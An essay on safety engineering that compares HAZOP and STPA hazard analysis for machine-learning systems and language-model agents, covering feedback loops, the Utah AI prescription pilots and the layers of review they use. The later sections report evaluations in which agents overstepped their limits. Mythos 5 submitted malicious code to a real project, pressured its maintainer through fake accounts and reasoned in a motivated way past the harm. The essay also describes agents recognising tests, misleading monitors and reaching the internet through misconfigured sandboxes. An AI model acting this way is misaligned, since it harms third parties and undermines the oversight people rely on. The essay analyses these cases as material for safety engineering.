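The flow sensors could measure up to 60 gallons per minute. Every nine months, maintenance staff planned to run both pumps at once, which would push the flow above that limit. All three sensors would then go out of range, and the controller would shut down a process that had plenty of cooling. Using a fault tree, the engineers had estimated a needless shutdown about once in 757 years, but this flaw would cause one about a thousand times as often, without any component failing.

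The HAZOP worksheet listed "higher flow" as a deviation and "both pumps on simultaneously" as its cause. In the effect column, the team had written that there was no meaningful effect, because high flow is good. The guidewords had therefore identified the deviation, but the team considered what extra coolant would do to the equipment and not how the controller would interpret the readings. The STPA teams worked backward from an unnecessary shutdown, asking what information would lead the controller to order one and then what could produce that information.

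Thomas reports that ten repetitions of the STPA exercise all found the flaw, although the count on another slide is seven teams. The participants were new to STPA and spent between 1 and 32 person-hours. The professional HAZOP team spent 120 person-hours, and another team spent more than 1,000 on a failure modes and effects analysis that also missed the flaw. But Thomas describes only one HAZOP, so a second HAZOP team might have filled in the effect column correctly. Thomas also calls the results "one data point" and says the examples are meant to show differences between the methods.

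The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published an account of another accident, in which a power cut stopped an ammonia plant and a compressor's oil tank exploded 30 minutes later. A leaking lid and the lack of an automatic trip on a nitrogen compressor contributed. According to the account, a HAZOP is very unlikely to find such a scenario because teams don't usually consider two problems at once. The missing trip resembles the fertilizer plant's missing requirement, but the reason given here is different and also applies to the radar worksheet, where each row changes only one number.

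### Correct predictions that lead to harm

A learned component can contribute to harm even when its predictions are right, because people act on them. Suppose the refinery trains a model to recognise vibrations that come before a pump failure. It flags 100 pumps, of which 90 would have failed within a month, and engineers replace all 100. The records now show 100 pumps with the warning pattern and no failures. If the refinery retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that the pattern is harmless and stop flagging pumps that show it.

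The original predictions were good, the engineers responded properly, and the training program fitted its data. The retrained model's failure to warn is a deviation, and a black-box worksheet would list it under "no warning". But the worksheet wouldn't show that successful maintenance was about to make it common. Testing the new model on the same records would make the missing warnings look correct. An STPA team that drew the maintenance records as feedback to the model would have a reason to ask whether those records show which pumps the engineers replaced, and why. The refinery could then inspect the replaced pumps and record which ones had been about to fail.

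People can also use a correct output for the wrong purpose. Suppose a hospital manager moves babies with low sepsis scores to a ward with fewer nurses. The scores may be accurate for babies in intensive care, where good hygiene and close attention help keep the risk low, but they don't show what the risk will be after the move. A better statement of intent would have made the output count as wrong in the earlier case of the car that followed old lane markings, but here the output is right for its stated purpose and the manager later introduces the hazard by using it for a different one.

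Kästner and two colleagues give a milder example in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which applies a modified STPA to an app that recommends walking trails. One hazard they found is that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Such a trail might be exactly what the user asked for, so comparing the request with the answer would reveal no error. They found this hazard by starting from the losses of everyone the app might affect. With help from a language model, they listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50.

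### Can a HAZOP team cover these hazards?

Defenders of HAZOP can reply that the hospital team could add nodes for the steps that people carry out around the model:

| Procedural node | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse examines each baby every four hours | Less frequent examination | Staff trust the alarm |
| Staff use the score to decide when to test | Score used for something other than testing | A manager needs a quick way to allocate beds |
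| Engineers record why they replaced a pump | No record of the reason | The form has no space for it |

The guidewords work well here once the team has included the step in the study. The team may leave it out if they work from a diagram of data flow between software components, because that diagram may stop at the doctor's screen. An STPA control diagram includes people from the start, although an analyst can still leave someone out.

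A missing requirement is harder to find with HAZOP. The IEC standard for HAZOP excludes the question of whether the design intent is correct, which supports Leveson on this point. The broader prompts at the end of a HAZOP, such as "start-up" and "shutdown", offer some protection. A fertilizer plant team that asked what every valve should do when the methanator shut down might have noticed the seal gas. But the team would have noticed it by questioning the design, since nothing deviated from it.

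In a summary of a published critique, the consultancy Primatech lists the focus on deviations and the limitations of guidewords among HAZOP's weaknesses. It suggests that teams aware of these weaknesses can partly compensate for them. The cooling system case supports this, because a rule requiring every "effect" entry to include the response of any controller that receives the reading would have directed the team to the flaw.

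Teams can also use both methods, as the analysts of the automated lane-centring system did. At the workshop where Thomas spoke, Mark Vernacchia and Jesse Johnston of General Motors gave another example, in which a touchscreen replaces a car's ignition key or start button. In their process, HAZOP helps establish whether the new control is critical to safety. Analysts then use STPA to explore what drivers might expect of it. For instance, a driver may get out without switching the car off, believing it won't roll away on a slope.

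The two methods suit different stages of a project. Leveson notes that STPA can begin before a detailed design exists, when requirements are still easy to change, whereas traditional methods need a fairly detailed drawing. A hospital could therefore use STPA to decide what the doctors and the alarm should each be responsible for, and later use HAZOP to examine the alarm's inputs and outputs in detail.

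The cost of the extra analysis is unclear. STPA was much quicker than HAZOP in both comparisons, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls it labour-intensive and too slow for rapid software development, and reports that developers often lack the expertise for it. Leveson says that other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, but that nobody has yet properly compared its cost with HAZOP's.

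### STPA also leaves the model closed

Analysts who choose STPA over HAZOP usually still treat the model as a black box. Rismani and colleagues drew their system boundaries around activities that somebody controls, such as collecting data, developing the model and using it. They observe that developers choose the data and the model's structure but don't control what it learns, which limits an analyst's ability to draw a boundary around the model itself. Kästner and colleagues also treat the language model in the trail app as an unreliable component, as a defender of black-box HAZOP would.

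Including the developers in the diagram does reveal some causes. For example, Rismani and colleagues list an unsafe control action in which the data team chooses input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these variables could look accurate in tests but give its warning only after the doctor already suspects an infection, which would defeat its purpose. A HAZOP team could find the same problem by treating data preparation as a node, as in HILLS.

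STPA has its own difficulty with learned components. In its fourth step, analysts work out what a controller's process model would have to contain for the controller to act unsafely. For the cooling system, engineers could do this by reading the rule that declared a sensor broken above 60 gallons per minute. If a neural network had made the decision, they would have had no such rule to read and might have been able to give only "model wrong" as the cause. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, acknowledges that the usual steps map clearly onto engineered components but must be reinterpreted for trained ones.

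Recent applications show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that it finds more hazards than HAZOP. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps apply with a few adaptations, based on their own experience of doing three case studies, and the trail app is a single illustration in a position paper. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats Leveson's point that a loss can follow when every component in a control loop works properly. It adds that badly timed actions may be especially hard to correct when an AI system acts much faster than the person supervising it. Researchers have since applied STPA to robots that assist with breast screening, in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), and to the most advanced general-purpose models, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss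 of Control Risk* (2026).

The dispute between Leveson and the defenders of HAZOP is mostly about how to draw the system around the model. Thomas shows the cooling system in both a piping diagram and a control diagram. The piping diagram follows the coolant, and the extra flow from a second pump looks harmless there. The control diagram shows the maintenance staff who switch on that pump, the flow reading sent to the controller, and the shutdown command the controller sends back.

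## Does the defence hold for language models and agents?

Most of the models in the worksheets so far have narrow outputs. The train's door model gives one of two answers, the cruise-control radar reports four numbers, and Molloy and McDermid needed only ten guidewords for the errors of a car's whole perception system. The black-box argument depends on outputs being narrow, because the team lists the possible wrong outputs instead of studying the model. But a language model can produce any text, and an agent, which is a language model that operates other software to carry out tasks, can also send messages and run programs.

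### Two rows for an agent

Suppose a factory uses an agent to order spare parts. It can email suppliers and run code on the stock records. The HAZOP team states the design intent as "order the parts that maintenance staff need, at a reasonable price", and applies "other than" to both outputs:

| Output | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Agent sends an email other than the one intended | Anything from a spelling mistake to a leaked contract or a huge unwanted order | Depends on the email |
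| Code | Agent runs code other than the code intended | Anything from a wrong total to deleted records or an attack on another company's computers | Depends on the code |

Both rows are accurate, but the team can't use them to judge how serious the deviation is or to choose a safeguard.

Some guidewords still work. "No email", "late email" and "more emails" (the agent sends the same order fifty times) each describe a specific problem, and a simple limit on the number of orders would deal with the last one. These guidewords cover whether, when and how often the agent acts, but most of the danger lies in what the email or program contains. Nearly all of that danger falls under "other than".

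Listing the wrong outputs doesn't work for language models and agents. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible emails to list. An agent with five tools that takes 20 steps can choose its tools in about 95 trillion different sequences, not counting the different ways it can use each tool. The sequence matters too. The factory may allow the agent to read price agreements and to email suppliers, but if the agent reads an agreement and then emails a supplier, it could reveal what a competitor charges.

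The team could divide "other than" into smaller categories, such as a wrong recipient, a false statement or a promise that nobody authorised. This checklist would be useful but, like Kästner's list of errors in suggested email replies, incomplete. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* states that the success of any HAZOP study depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together. For these two rows, success depends almost entirely on these two things, because the guideword doesn't point anyone towards a particular problem.

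*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogues risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. It includes HAZOP and design measures such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage can't spread. For an agent, engineers may need to create the compartments before using HAZOP, since a HAZOP team can do little until somebody has limited what the agent can produce.

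### Narrowing the output: acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 shows how a narrow output makes HAZOP usable again. An AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from a set of preapproved treatments, and it can't prescribe anything else. The pilot is limited to adults without severe acne and to treatments applied to the skin.

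Suppose the list contains eight treatments and the system can also refer a patient to a physician. It then has nine possible outputs. If exactly one is right for each patient, the system can give a wrong output in place of the right one in 72 ways, and a dermatologist could consider them all before the pilot began. The number would be the same if a language model made the choice, as long as ordinary software rejected any answer other than those nine.

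The team might state the intent as "give each patient the approved treatment that suits them, and refer anyone whom none of them suits". The rows could then read:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No treatment for a patient who needs one | Acne persists |
| More | A stronger treatment than the patient needs | Irritated skin |
| Less | A cream for severe acne that needs oral drugs | Scarring while the patient waits for the cream to work |
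| As well as | Two treatments that irritate the skin when used together | Irritated skin; patient stops both |
| Other than (treatment) | A treatment that doctors avoid in pregnancy, for a pregnant patient | Possible harm to the baby |
| Other than (condition) | An acne treatment for something else, such as rosacea or skin cancer | Late diagnosis |
| Late | A refill that arrives after the treatment has run out | Acne returns |
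| Intermittent | Different treatments for two photographs of the same face | At least one is unsuitable |

A physician can judge how serious each of these is, and engineers can build safeguards for several of them. For example, the app could ask about pregnancy, and a fixed rule could remove unsuitable treatments before the model chooses.

The short list limits the harm a treatment can do, but a patient can still be harmed by not getting the right one. A patient with skin cancer who receives a harmless cream may wait months before seeing a dermatologist. The row for a mistaken condition is therefore probably the most serious, and a team that looked only at the list of drugs might not have written it.

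The worksheet is also valid only while the list stays short. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the state's permission to the services in Nolla's proposal and requires written approval from all the parties for any change to it, so Nolla can't add oral drugs without the state's knowledge. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs, which gives it a financial reason to find errors early.

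### What each stage of review would catch

For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage gives the most protection because the physician can stop any error they recognise. But if the physician sees only the photographs and answers that the model used, both may miss a condition that an in-person examination would reveal.

The first stage is also short. Even if the system makes no errors with 100 patients, the formula for failure-free tests rules out only error rates above about 3 in 100. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some disagreements would be harmless, since two dermatologists may also choose different creams.

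In the second stage, up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. The physician can now correct an error but not prevent it. A day's delay matters little if a cream is too weak, but a patient with an allergy may react on the first night. The larger number of patients helps to reveal rarer errors. An error that affects 1 patient in 200 has a 39 per cent chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 92 per cent chance among the first 500.

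After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week. This should catch a fault that affects many patients, such as one an update introduces, but it is much less effective against rare errors. If the physician reviewed 10 per cent of prescriptions, about ten patients on average would have received a given kind of wrong prescription by the time the physician saw one.

In a different Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10 per cent. Counting by class ensures that physicians review the less common drugs too. By contrast, if one of Nolla's acne treatments suits only 1 patient in 50, physicians will have reviewed only about two prescriptions for it among the first 100 patients when the system starts to prescribe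 alone.

None of Nolla's three stages clearly covers the "no" row. Physicians review prescriptions, and a patient whom the system wrongly turns away has no prescription to review. The Doctronic pilot has a partial remedy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any time.

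### Errors that serve a purpose

Kästner describes a model as an unreliable component, which suggests that its errors, like a pump's failures, have no purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026 that this assumption is doubtful for some agents.

UK AISI gave Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer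 into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

According to Cyber Daily, AISI had configured the exercise wrongly, leaving it with no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't realised that it needed to forbid such methods explicitly. Part of the design intent, that the model should leave outsiders alone, was missing from the model's instructions. A HAZOP team might have helped, because applying the guide word "no" to the task would have led it to the deviation "no permitted way to finish", and it would then have had to ask what the agent would do next.

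Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated responses, so nobody was at risk. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

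The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. If the mistakes had been random, some should have favoured stopping.

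Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They suggest training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but acknowledge their evidence for this is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

One-sided errors don't prove that a model has an aim, since a detector that always misses wheelchair users also makes one-sided errors. For safety, it matters more whether the model tries to get round a safeguard. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and less often the harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, but its reasoning also mostly cited obstacles,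 so it might try if an attack were easier.

Repeated attempts change the calculation in a fault tree. Suppose a safeguard misses 1 harmful action in 100. A single random error has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but an agent that makes 100 different attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. An agent that learns from each refusal could succeed more often. An engineer who multiplies the model's error rate by 1 in 100 will therefore overstate the protection, unless the safeguard stops the agent after its first refused attempt.

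A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning can also be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. The model's mistaken conclusion would have misled the monitor too, which is a common-cause failure. Software that only checks whether an email address is on an approved list doesn't have this weakness.

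Other evidence suggests that purposeful errors vary by model and task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Engineers therefore can't assume that an agent will behave like Mythos 5, but they still can't treat its errors as independent of the safeguards.

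### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

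Test evidence can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model passes 300 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well in those, only about 30 tests show how it behaves otherwise. Those 30 rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10, instead of 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results give no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, however many tests the developers run.

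Testers also have trouble measuring how often a model recognises a test, because it may notice one without saying so in its written output. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its reasoning stated that the results from its tools were fake. It might behave better if it believed its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes make the same judgement during real work. They cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent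 of its internal traffic. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

Reviewing real work avoids part of this problem. If Utah's physicians choose their weekly sample at random after the system has prescribed, a model cannot predict which patients they will pick.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Defenders of the black-box approach can reply that an agent's motives don't matter if it lacks the means to do harm. An agent without internet access can't attack a stranger's software, whether by accident or on purpose. UK AISI similarly says that its own test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

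The factory could apply this to its ordering agent by letting it write only to 12 approved suppliers, on a form with one field for a part number and one for a quantity of up to 20. The agent could run its code on a copy of the stock records, in an environment with no outside connection. Ordinary rows such as "wrong part", "more parts than needed" and "order sent twice" would then replace the two useless ones. A monthly spending limit would also cap the factory's losses on unwanted parts, even if the agent were trying to waste money. A shortage of a critical part could cost more, so the team would still need a row for "no order".

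This protection disappears if the limits don't work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case was not discovered until August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

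HAZOP is well suited to preventing this kind of mistake because a network boundary is ordinary engineering with a clear design intent. "More access than intended" is an obvious deviation, and a program could check for it before each run by trying to reach an outside address.

Limits also don't help when the work requires the dangerous permission. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately allowed access to the open internet in its test to see what the models could do. AISI no longer makes such access standard in its cyber tests, but many businesses want agents for work that needs it. If the factory wants its agent to find new suppliers and negotiate with them, a form with two fields won't be enough. An agent that maintains software has to write code, and restricting where it saves the code doesn't restrict what the code does when somebody else runs it.

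The factory could have a programmer approve each change, as Utah's physicians approve the first prescriptions. But the physician checks one treatment from a short list, while the programmer may have to read 2,000 lines of code and the agent's explanation of them. The agent can influence the programmer through that explanation. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure the person who had to approve its code.
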